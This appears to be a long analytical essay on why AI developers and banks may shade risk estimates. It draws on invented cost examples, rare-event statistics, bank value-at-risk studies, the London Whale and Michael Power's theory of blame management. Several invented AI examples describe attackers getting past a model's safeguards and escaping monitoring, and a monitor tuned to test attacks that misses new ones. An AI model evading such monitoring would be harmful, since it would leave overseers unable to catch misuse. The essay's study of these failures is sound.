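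An invented example shows how strongly a company can be tempted to understate a risk. Suppose its safety framework delays any launch with more than a 0.5% chance of causing a particular disaster, and the safety team believes the chance is 1%. If the team reports 1%, the delay costs the company $200 million. If it reports 0.4%, the launch goes ahead. If the disaster then happened, there would be a 50% chance that a court or regulator held the company responsible, which would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of the low report is 1% × 50% × $10 billion = $50 million, so understating the risk saves the company $150 million on average.

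The comparison assumes that the delay eliminates the risk. If some risk remained, honesty would cost more than $200 million. The table shows the results when the other assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of reporting 0.4% | Cost of an honest report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $200 million | 0.4% |
| The company is certain to be held responsible | $100 million | $200 million | 0.4% |
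| Evidence of the false report triples the loss to $30 billion | $150 million | $200 million | 0.4% |
| Both of these | $300 million | $200 million | Honest report |
| The true chance of disaster is 5% | $250 million | $200 million | Honest report |
| Safeguards are nearly ready, so the delay costs $40 million | $50 million | $40 million | Honest report |

Better detection alone would not make honesty worthwhile, because the chance of being held responsible cannot rise above 100%. The company can do the most about the last row. If it prepares safeguards before the estimate arrives, a high figure delays it by weeks instead of months, and the team is under less pressure to avoid one.

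A worse disaster may not change the answer. If it did $100 billion of damage and the company was worth $10 billion, the company could still lose only $10 billion. Its expected loss from the low report would stay at $50 million, while the expected damage to everyone would be $1 billion. Companies therefore have too little financial reason to be honest about the largest catastrophes, where honesty matters most. The executive who approves the launch may have even less reason, since the delay would count against this year's results and the disaster might come after they have left.

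The company could also report 1% and launch anyway, if its framework allowed exceptions. Suppose that seeing the figure raises the chance that a jury holds the company responsible to 80%, and that punitive damages raise the loss to $15 billion. The expected cost is then 1% × 80% × $15 billion = $120 million. The risk taken is the same as with the false report, but the expected cost is $70 million higher because the honest number is on file.

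### When a record protects its owner

Companies can also get into legal trouble for not assessing risks. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so failing to assess an obvious danger can itself be evidence of carelessness. Some courts have gone further and encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites a California Supreme Court decision to that effect, issued two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury. Schwartz believed many companies still hesitated to do such analyses because jurors found them unconscionable.

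Punishing an employee who warns about a risk can also be expensive for the company. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could hear why Copp had left Ford, because firing an executive for advocating safety was relevant to whether the company had acted with malice. If an AI developer pushed out a safety researcher over a high estimate, both the estimate and the departure might be used against it.

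The outcome seems to depend mostly on what the company did after the analysis. In Viscusi's sequel, the company that fared best could show that similar studies had led it to reinforce doors and add stability controls. The share of participants favouring punitive damages fell to 76%, and the median award was no higher than for a company with no analysis. Outside approval can also help. A Texas court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seatbelt part because the design matched ones the regulator had found acceptable. The record does most harm when it shows that the company knew of a danger and a cheap remedy but did nothing, as Ford's 1971 report did.

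For an AI developer, this means that a high estimate is a liability mainly if the company launches without responding to it. But the safety team often has to write the estimate before it knows what executives will do. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a report that lists tests, reviews and sign-offs but gives no probability. Such a report would be evidence of diligence if someone accused the company of failing to look for risks, and it would give the other side no figure to read to a jury. This legal risk gives a company a strong reason to keep producing risk documents but leave out the estimate, a pattern that the cost of the work could not explain.

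Attorney-client privilege is another way for developers to keep an estimate out of court, though a poor one. It covers confidential communications made for legal advice but not the underlying facts, and a company can lose it by sharing the document with outsiders. A developer that wanted to keep an estimate privileged could not give it to independent evaluators or include it in a public risk report. If the developer also shared it with only a few executives, many of the people who make decisions about the model would never see it.

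Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour instead. If a company followed the government's procedures for such analyses and used the government's value for a life, plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis against it. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that a safety measure was worth the money and the company still left it out. The safe harbour would remove much of the penalty for honest work without excusing companies that ignored the result. But it depends on an accepted method, which car safety has. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI allows one-word scores, so a safe harbour tied to it would protect a company that wrote "moderate" as much as one that wrote 3%.

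## Why a low estimate of a rare harm is hard to refute and easy to shade

The temptation to understate a risk matters more when the harm is rare, because events rarely reveal soon that the estimate was too low. Even at several times the estimated rate, a rare harm would usually not occur for a long time.

### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose the true chance of a severe harm is 1% a year and a company reports 0.1%. If the years are independent, the probability of ten years without an event is 0.99^10, or 0.904. If the company's figure were right, it would be 0.990. Ten years without an event favour the company's figure over the true one, but only by a factor of 0.990 / 0.904 = 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would now give the company's figure a 52% chance of being right.

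| Years without an event | Probability if the risk is 1% a year | Probability if the risk is 0.1% a year | Factor by which the record favours 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.951 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.741 | 15 |

Statisticians often start to doubt a hypothesis when their results had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. To find how many event-free trials would cast that much doubt on a risk *p*, we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small risks, *n* is roughly 3/*p*, a result known as the rule of three. It takes about 300 years without an event to cast that much doubt on a risk of 1% a year, and about 3,000 years for a risk of 0.1% a year.

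The rule limits companies as much as their critics. A company that reports 0.1% would need a clean record of 300 years to show even that the risk is below 1%. Pooling the records of ten developers would cut this to 30 years, but they would release many different models in that time, so the pooled record would not describe any one of them.

A disaster would be much stronger evidence. One event in ten years is about nine times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 0.1%. But even at 1% a year, the chance of a disaster in a decade is less than 10%, and the evidence would come too late for the people harmed. The company could also say it was unlucky, since at 0.1% a year about one decade in a hundred would still contain a disaster.

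### Scoring rules reward honesty too weakly

Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty with a scoring rule, which grades forecasters on the probability they gave to what happened. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting what they believe. One such rule is the log score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured in nats. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This penalty is lowest where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero, which gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) and therefore *q* = *p*.

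| | Reports 1% (the truth) | Reports 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in a quiet year | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Penalty in a year with an event | 4.605 | 6.908 |
| Average penalty per year | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Reporting a 1% annual risk as 0.1% lowers a forecaster's expected logarithmic score by about 0.014 nats a year. Saying that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads reduces it by more, about 0.020 nats per toss. The low estimate also scores better than the accurate one in 99 years out of 100. A single event would wipe out the advantage built up over about 250 quiet years, but that is longer than any analyst stays in the job.

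A company could pay staff according to their scores, but the payments would have to be absurdly large to offset the gain from shading an estimate. In the earlier invented example, reporting 0.4% instead of 1% avoided a $200 million delay. That report lowers the expected score by only about 0.003 nats, so each nat would have to be worth about $63 billion to cancel the saving. Proper scoring works far better on questions that are settled often, such as a safety team's forecasts of next quarter's test results.

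### Small cuts multiply

An estimate built from a chain of steps is also easy to shade without making any one number look wrong. The table shows an invented example for a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, first with honest figures and then with each figure cut by a third.

| Step, given that the earlier ones happen | Honest estimate | Cut by a third |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model for an attack this year | 90% | 60% |
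| The group gets past the model's safeguards | 60% | 40% |
| The model gives essential help | 50% | 33% |
| The group breaks into its target | 40% | 27% |
| The attack spreads to other organisations | 30% | 20% |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion | 30% | 20% |
| **All six** | **0.97%** | **0.085%** |

If an estimate multiplies six probabilities and each is divided by 1.5, the total falls by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. A reviewer who believes the fourth figure should be 40% would struggle to prove that 27% is wrong. If six people each supplied one figure and chose the less alarming of two reasonable numbers, they could understate the total elevenfold without any of them deciding to. A single score on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, is even harder to examine because it has no steps to dispute.

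Excess caution multiplies in the same way, so a team that pads every step can badly overstate a risk. Honest errors should fall on both sides and partly cancel. If each is as likely to be high as low, all six will be low only one time in 64. An outside panel that found every figure below its own would have some reason to be suspicious, unless the panel's own estimates tended to be too high.

### A test that works on daily losses

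Economists have studied banks to check whether organisations shade their estimates in practice. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, allow large banks to estimate some of their risks with their own models, and a higher estimate means they need more capital. Capital is expensive to raise, especially for a bank that is already short of it.

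Banks usually estimate trading risk with value-at-risk. A bank whose one-day value-at-risk is $50 million at 99% confidence expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss is called an exception. Regulators check the model by backtesting, which compares past risk estimates with what then happened. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires banks to count their exceptions every quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

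An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in that time. The Basel standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sort the results into zones. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber and ten or more in the red, where the model almost certainly has a problem. In the current BIS table, the multiplier used to set capital rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red, so a bank with a bad record needs up to a third more capital for the same estimate.

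The zones are a compromise between penalising accurate models for bad luck and missing inaccurate ones. The BIS calculates that an accurate model produces exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of samples, so some banks with accurate models end up in the amber zone by chance. The same binomial formula gives the probability that an inaccurate model passes.

| Share of days on which losses exceed the bank's figure | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of staying in the green zone |
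|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 25 | About 1 in 10 million |

A bank that understates the frequency of large losses by half has a fair chance of passing a year's test, but one that understates it tenfold has almost none. A company that understates a yearly 1% risk tenfold has a 90% chance of going a decade without an event that would challenge its estimate. The bank's error is easier to detect because the bank has 250 results a year, while the company has one. Trading days aren't fully independent, and bad ones cluster in crises, so the real test is somewhat less reliable than the table suggests.

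Even this test does not cover catastrophes. It counts the days on which losses exceed a limit but ignores how far they exceed it. A trader who sells insurance against a market crash might earn a small profit on 999 days and ruin the bank on the thousandth, with a perfect backtesting record until then.

The data can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many American and international banks tested their models on profits that included fees and intraday trading, neither of which value-at-risk is meant to cover. Suppose a bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million loses $12 million on its positions and earns $3 million in fees. It records a loss of $9 million and therefore no exception. The study found, using both simulations and bank data, that this practice could lead to faulty models being accepted.

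### What banks reported when capital ran short

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines exceptions, the times when a bank's losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk, at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter whatever the bank trades, because a bank that takes bigger risks should also report a bigger value-at-risk. If exceptions rise when a bank is short of capital, its estimate is probably too low.

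A bank whose capital ratio fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them. Begley and colleagues estimate that this effect amounts to understating value-at-risk by about 20%. That would reduce the capital such a bank needed for trading risks by a fifth, and the requirement averaged $1.7 billion per bank in 2008. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

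A rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, so their capital and models failed together. To distinguish this from deliberate shading, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and amber zones. A bank that already expected to land in the amber zone had less to lose from another exception. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that expected to stay in the green zone.

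That gap is hard to interpret because a bank with many recent exceptions may have a bad model. The link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger above the line, which is more useful evidence, but the study had only 24 observations in the amber group, too few to rule out the innocent explanation.

From 2002 to 2006, the same banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, about a seventh of what accurate models should produce. On average they were overstating their risks, perhaps to avoid extra scrutiny. This counts against the idea that companies always understate their risks, and suggests that a frequent test with a penalty attached can make estimates more cautious, at least while capital is plentiful.

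### Different banks, same borrower

Banks also estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Large companies often borrow from several banks through a single syndicated loan, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates for the same company at the same time. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the loan, using data on 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013.

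Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability that a loan would default. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate 0.07 percentage points lower, and the median estimate was 0.7%. Across loan portfolios, the gap between the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

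Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low default estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, to account for its comfort with risk, and allowed for how selective it was about the loans it joined. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks left some of what they knew about borrowers out of the reported figures.

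The study compares banks with one another, so it can't show whether the low estimates were wrong or the high ones too cautious. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large differences in the estimates of nine big American banks lending to the same borrowers, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences partly to banks' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives, and much of the disagreement may therefore be honest.

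### German loans before and after the rule

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on actual defaults as well as estimates. In 2007 Germany began to let banks use their own models to set the capital for their loans, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study took up the option. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans for which its estimate of default determined the capital it needed and others for which it did not.

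This meant the same firm might have one loan from a bank where the estimate counted towards capital and another from a bank where it did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default in the next year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it counted towards capital.

These loans were no safer. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012, compared with an average estimate of 1.8%. The banks also charged more interest on them, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9% on the other loans. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk and priced it in but did not report it.

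The estimates were furthest off where default was rarest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted, about nine times the reported rate. For the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the reported one. Required capital rises most steeply when the estimated default probability is low, so shading the lowest estimates saved the most money. If the capital formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans.

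Some of the ninefold gap would have appeared even if every estimate had been honest. Sorting loans by their estimates puts the accidental underestimates in the lowest group, so that group does worse than expected. This sorting effect can't explain why the estimates were too low on average, or why they were lower for the same firm when capital depended on them.

The gap was visible only across a large number of loans. The lowest group held nearly 60,000 loan records. The reported figure implied about 36 defaults among them, while the actual default rate implied about 315. Even at the actual rate, a supervisor looking at 100 such loans would have had a 59% chance of seeing no defaults in a year. Supervisors were examining hundreds of models one at a time, and they could not see the interest rates.

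The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing customers, which supervisors might have noticed. When a loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. The error was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and one percentage point larger in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of new borrowers.

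Competition between banks could be a more innocent explanation for the new loans. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model gives the lowest risk estimate may offer the best terms and win the business. Its loan book then fills up with borrowers whose risk it has underestimated, though nobody has shaded an estimate. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the higher interest rates suggest the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. They also say their paper is not about outright fraud. The effect on depositors was the same whether or not the banks knew, because the banks had less capital than the regulator intended.

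### The London Whale

A model can also lower an estimate while the risk rises. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes such a case. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of the office's London traders took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

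In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk exceeded its limit and helped push the whole bank over its limit. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit while staff finished a new model. When the office switched to that model at the end of the month, its value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although it had not halved its positions. Over the first quarter, the traders increased the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. It eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

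Value-at-risk describes a single day, so a loss spread over months doesn't by itself prove that the $66 million estimate was wrong. But in May the bank went back from the new model to the old one, which nearly doubled its published average value-at-risk for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff ran the new model on spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This roughly halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved. The bank had also believed that the old model was too conservative, so an honest error is a plausible alternative to the view that staff rigged the number. Still, the office was over its risk limit and waiting for a lower estimate. Staff would probably have looked much more closely at a mistake that doubled it.

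Other measures were already showing trouble. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. A separate calculation of the portfolio's possible loss over a year came to $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk officer in the office dismissed the results as "garbage".

The bank studies and the London Whale support the premise that estimates drift downwards when a high figure is expensive and a low one is hard to check. They can't show how much AI developers shade their estimates. Banks had a formula that turned each estimate directly into a capital requirement, whereas most developers' launch decisions depend on capability thresholds and judgement. On the other hand, supervisors had far more data for checking a bank's estimates than anyone has for checking estimates of catastrophic AI risk.

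### Can near misses fill the gap?

One objection to this arithmetic is that rare disasters usually have more frequent precursors. An AI company may never see a catastrophic cyberattack that used its model, but it sees attempts, some of which get further than others. Precursors can also change an official rating, as cybersecurity incidents did at Anthropic in 2026.

As an invented example, suppose a company faces 20 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a major attack. One in ten gets past the safeguards, one in ten of those escapes the company's monitoring, and one in twenty of those ends in severe harm. The chance of severe harm is then about 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1% a year.

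| Stage reached | Expected number in five years |
|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 100 |
| Gets past the safeguards | 10 |
| Also escapes monitoring | 1 |
| Ends in severe harm | 0.05 |

If the company claimed a risk of 0.1% because its safeguards stopped 99 attempts in 100, five years of records would almost certainly refute the claim, since the company would have expected one failure and seen about ten. This answers the objection that nobody can check such an estimate. The company could learn even faster by hiring people to attack the safeguards. The records help only if staff log every attempt and keep the definition of a serious attempt fixed, and attempts that escape monitoring are the hardest to log.

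If the company instead reached 0.1% by estimating that only one undetected attempt in 200 ends in severe harm, five years of records would barely test that estimate. About one attempt would have reached that stage, and it would probably have ended harmlessly whether the true figure was one in 20 or one in 200. By the rule of three, the company would need about 60 harmless cases to cast doubt on a figure of one in 20, which would take 300 years at this rate. A team that wanted a lower total could therefore cut this estimate without changing any of its well-tested numbers.

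## Michael Power on managing blame instead of harm

The fourth premise is that outsiders who cannot test a low estimate can still check the document that contains it. Its writers then learn to satisfy the check. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, has spent about thirty years studying how this happens, with examples mostly from accountancy firms, banks and universities.

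### How audit risk came to include the auditor

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. In the 1980s audit firms began to organise this work around "audit risk", the chance that the accounts contain a serious error and the audit misses it. The client's business may be prone to errors, its controls may fail to catch them, and the auditor may check a sample that doesn't contain them or fail to recognise them in one that does.

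Power (2004) recounts in *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to chartered accountants, that audit firms gradually widened the term to cover their own losses of money and reputation. He calls misstated accounts the primary risk and the auditor's own losses the secondary risk.

Suppose an auditor doubts that a client will collect £10 million its customers owe. Looking into the customers' finances would reduce the primary risk, which is that the accounts are wrong. A letter from the client's directors confirming the debts would reduce the secondary risk, which is that the auditor is blamed, because the auditor could produce it in court. But the accounts would be almost as likely to be wrong. Dropping the client would remove the auditor's risk entirely but wouldn't protect the investors.

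Power considers this behaviour rational for a single firm. He worries about the whole profession doing the same, because society gives accountants a monopoly on audits so that somebody will manage the primary risk. He sees the same shift among insurers, government agencies and others who manage risks for the public.

A company can also suffer badly over a harm it has assessed carefully. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, in the deep Atlantic. Shell had calculated that this would do the least environmental damage, but campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol stations. Power dates the modern practice of managing reputation from this episode. An executive could reasonably conclude that public reaction deserves as much attention as the estimate of harm.

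### From a scandal to a certified process

The process Power describes usually starts with a failure. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires directors to evaluate and report on their company's internal controls over financial reporting, the routines that staff use to prevent and catch errors in the accounts. It also requires auditors to give an opinion on these controls, which had previously been largely a private matter. When a British family doctor, Harold Shipman, was found to have murdered his patients, officials similarly turned to the systems for registering and monitoring doctors.

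Whether controls work depends on errors and frauds that have not happened yet, and an auditor who publicly certifies the controls may be sued. Auditors have therefore preferred to give opinions on the process managers followed. Section 404 also required an opinion on whether the controls were effective, and American regulators reportedly expected one in five of these opinions to contain reservations. Power still predicted that the reports would settle into standard, defensive wording.

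Some regulators also reward companies for their paperwork. The UK's Financial Services Authority, for example, planned to inspect companies less closely if their control systems looked good. Employees at those companies face more and more detailed rules, each of which they could be caught breaking. Even if every rule is reasonable, they spend more time proving they followed the process and less on the risk itself. Power (2008) adds in *Organized Uncertainty* that demands for proof create new risks to reputation, which give companies a reason to keep more records.

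Honest opinions become harder to find as a result. Power's simplest example is the reference a university teacher writes for a student. References have become so bland that employers learn little from them and hire consultants to check applicants instead.

In the bank studies, banks with little capital had a reason to shade their numbers down. Power's argument predicts that someone avoiding blame will instead want a statement that looks acceptable whatever happens. An analyst who writes 1% may look complacent after a disaster, and one who writes 5% may look alarmist after ten quiet years. "Moderate, in line with our methodology" is safe in both cases. Fear of blame can even lead people to exaggerate risk. Power mentions press predictions that British accountants and lawyers would respond to new money-laundering rules by reporting clients to the authorities just to protect themselves.

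### The risk management of nothing

After the financial crisis, Power applied his argument to enterprise risk management, which many large companies use to manage all their risks in one system. The board sets a "risk appetite", the amount of risk the company is willing to bear, and managers use controls to stay within it. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) argues that this idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the crisis. A single figure hides disagreements within the company about which risks are acceptable. Power would rather have managers keep negotiating risk appetite.

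He also argues that the method follows "the logic of the audit trail", a preference for whatever staff can record step by step for later inspection. A bank can document its own controls this way, but it has much more trouble documenting how its survival depends on other banks. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, a review that quotes the essay at length, includes Power's explanation that filling in records serves as a "defence against anxiety". The work is hard but comfortable, and people put off the uncomfortable task of imagining how the company might fail.

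Regulators and professional associations continued to endorse risk appetite after the essay appeared. Marshall and Chipulu (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, describe these endorsements as widespread, and several that they cite date from 2011 to 2013. Power's criticism also applies to some attempts to quantify AI risk, because a company can file a probability as easily as the word "moderate", and a precise figure may be even more comforting.

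### A record with two uses

In later essays Power distinguishes "riskwork", the work of managing a risk, from "auditwork", the work of showing others that someone has managed it. The same document can serve both purposes. Power (2019) observes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that ticking an item on a take-off checklist helps a pilot fly safely and also leaves a trace for an inspector. Pilots seldom object to changes in their checklists, because other pilots usually design them and they fit the way pilots already work.

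Staff may use a risk register to decide what to fix or to prove later that they had thought of everything, and field studies can show which they do. The later essays are more cautious than the 2004 lecture because they treat the strength of the second use as a question to answer by observation.

Researchers have made few such observations. Hardy, Maguire and colleagues, including Power, searched nine leading management journals for their 2020 review, *Organizing risk*. They found 120 articles on risk from the previous twenty years, of which only 18 dealt with how organisations handle risk.

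The 2019 paper also explains why people come to like records they once thought pointless. In Power's partly fictional example, a chief executive emails a researcher to say her work helped him. Her university later has to prove its research has an impact outside academia. She thinks the exercise is crude but submits the email at her dean's request. Her case gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start asking for advice. Eventually she goes looking for such emails.

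Every email in this story is genuine. A safety team could change in the same way if executives praised its thorough reports and seldom mentioned its estimates. After a few years, its members might sincerely believe that a thorough report is a good assessment.

### Three neighbouring ideas

Several ideas resemble Power's but call for different remedies. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

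The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate while their daily work carries on separately. They called this decoupling. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later described means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a procedure but it has little connection with its purpose. Power's audit society is closer to means-ends decoupling, because the employees he describes take the procedure seriously.

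Another sociologist, Lee Clarke, wrote in the 1990s about "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody has much experience handling, such as a huge oil spill at sea. Organisations use these plans to persuade the public that they have the danger under control.

| Idea | What goes wrong | Invented example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Staff improve a score without improving what it was meant to measure | Engineers tune a monitor to catch the 20 attacks in the company's test, and it misses most new ones |
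| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Staff ignore the formal procedure | Company policy requires a safety review before launch, but engineers launch first |
| Means-ends decoupling | Staff follow a procedure that does little for its purpose | The review always takes place on time, but its questions could not reveal a dangerous model |
| Fantasy document | Planners promise control that nobody has shown to be possible | The company has a plan to withdraw a model from every customer within an hour and has never tried it |
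| Secondary risk (Power) | Fear of blame decides what staff write | An analyst who believes the risk is 3% writes "moderate" |

The company could deal with the first problem by keeping its test attacks secret, the second by enforcing the policy, and the fantasy document by holding a drill. Stricter enforcement would probably worsen the problem Power describes, because the analyst could be blamed for more. AI disclosure laws could have the same effect if they add headings to a report without making anyone test its conclusions.

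### How good is the evidence?

Power's evidence is weaker than his account of the mechanism. The lecture starts from his reading of twenty years of accountancy magazines, where he noticed that risk management began to appear regularly only in the mid-1990s. He says this was not a formal analysis and calls his observations "impressionistic".

In *There is no such thing as an audit society* (2007), the accounting scholar Josephine Maltby criticises Power's earlier claim that auditing has spread through society and displaced real accountability. Much of her criticism also applies to his work on blame. She accuses him of an "aversion to empirics" and quotes his advice that researchers should look for evidence of auditing's negative consequences. She also cites a study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically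 and had even declined. They suggested that Power had chosen his cases because they already showed the effect he wanted to explain. A researcher who studied only companies that had suffered a scandal would make the same mistake, because the study would leave out companies that kept similar records and stayed out of trouble.

Power has accepted part of this criticism. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, agreed that many of his claims needed more empirical support. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, again discusses the choice of cases, along with his focus on the United Kingdom and the lack of a mechanism. He offers the audit-trail model as an answer. The model supplies a mechanism, but it rests on theory and illustrations, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

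Power himself raises the objection that reputation may be a primary asset. A company that depends on its brand has good reason to protect it, and preventing harm is one way to do so. But a company can also protect its reputation without preventing harm if outsiders can't tell good prevention from good presentation, which is often the case with rare harms. Power replies that employees still worry about being blamed personally, regardless of what is good for the company. That seems right, since individual employees write the risk estimates.

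Records also help people catch wrongdoing. Power notes that computer security staff use them to detect fraud and unauthorised access. Maltby mentions a 1997 Ernst & Young audit that revealed lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam. Companies responded to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with far more documentation than it required, but according to Power, the Act eventually drew attention to internal controls. An AI developer without a log of attempted misuse could not learn from its near misses.

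The theory's most serious problem is that it may be able to explain any outcome. Staff who resist new paperwork are at the first stage of Power's model, and staff who welcome it have reached the third. Maltby complains that anyone who defends auditing appears in Power's work as gullible or dependent on it. The 2019 paper does offer testable propositions, such as that people who expect blame will keep more elaborate records, but Power adds that a single counter-example would not necessarily undermine the general logic. The theory is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as proof that any particular company's risk work has decayed.

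### Power's remedies

The lecture ends with proposals for organisations and for politics. Power says organisations should regularly examine how their control systems affect people's behaviour, avoid blaming staff who report problems, and experiment more and worry less about compliance. He recommends using scenario exercises to imagine alternatives, without treating the results as predictions.

In politics, Power wants the public to accept that reasonable judgements can turn out wrong. Professionals would have "safe havens" to give honest opinions, but they would remain accountable and would still be punished for dishonest ones. He doubts that changing liability law would achieve much on its own, because defensive habits have become part of how organisations work. If he is right, Viscusi's legal safe harbour would help less than its design suggests.

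Power calls his proposals idealistic and incomplete. No organisation has much reason to adopt them first, since a developer that published a risk estimate of 0.5% to 3% would look more dangerous than a competitor that wrote "low". It is also hard to ask the people who get hurt to tolerate failure. Power gives the example of Equitable Life, a British insurer. The financial system could absorb its failure, but many customers experienced it as a catastrophe. Maltby suspects that the whole complaint comes from professionals who resent being held to account. Her suspicion would be reasonable if an AI company asked the public to trust its experts while it profited from their conclusions.

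### What would show that Power is wrong about a company

Power suggests measuring the share of people's work that goes into representing, reporting and evaluating performance. Suppose a safety team works 4,000 hours a quarter, with 2,800 spent on testing models and estimating harm and 1,200 on documentation. After an embarrassing incident, the company hires more staff and the total rises to 6,000. If testing and estimation still take 2,800 hours, all the added time has gone into documentation, and its share has risen from 30% to 53%. Power's account would predict a shift like this, and the prediction would fail if testing and estimation rose to 4,200 hours and documentation to 1,800, which would keep the share at 30%.

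Counting hours alone can mislead, because some work both reduces harm and protects against blame, like the pilot's tick. A better test is a case where reducing harm increases the risk of blame. Suppose the team discovers that the 1% in its last report should have been 4%. No outsider could have found the mistake, and the next report is not due for five months. A team that mainly wanted to avoid blame would wait, or replace the figure with a vaguer phrase. If the team corrected the report within a week and told the launch committee why, and did the same with later mistakes, Power would be wrong about that company.

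## Risk registers and safety cases: what studies and inquiries found

Power's theory needs evidence of how people use risk records, and other researchers have supplied some. Most studied risk registers by interviewing project managers, bank risk officers and executives. A British inquiry also examined a safety case in detail after an aircraft caught fire.

### A register in three lines

The invented risk register below belongs to an AI company whose staff score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

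| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage of the company's service | 3 | 4 | 12 | Head of operations | Rent a backup data centre by June |
| Customer data leak through a plug-in | 3 | 3 | 9 | Head of security | Test plug-ins every quarter |
| Thieves copy the company's best model | 1 | 5 | 5 | Head of security | Continue monitoring |

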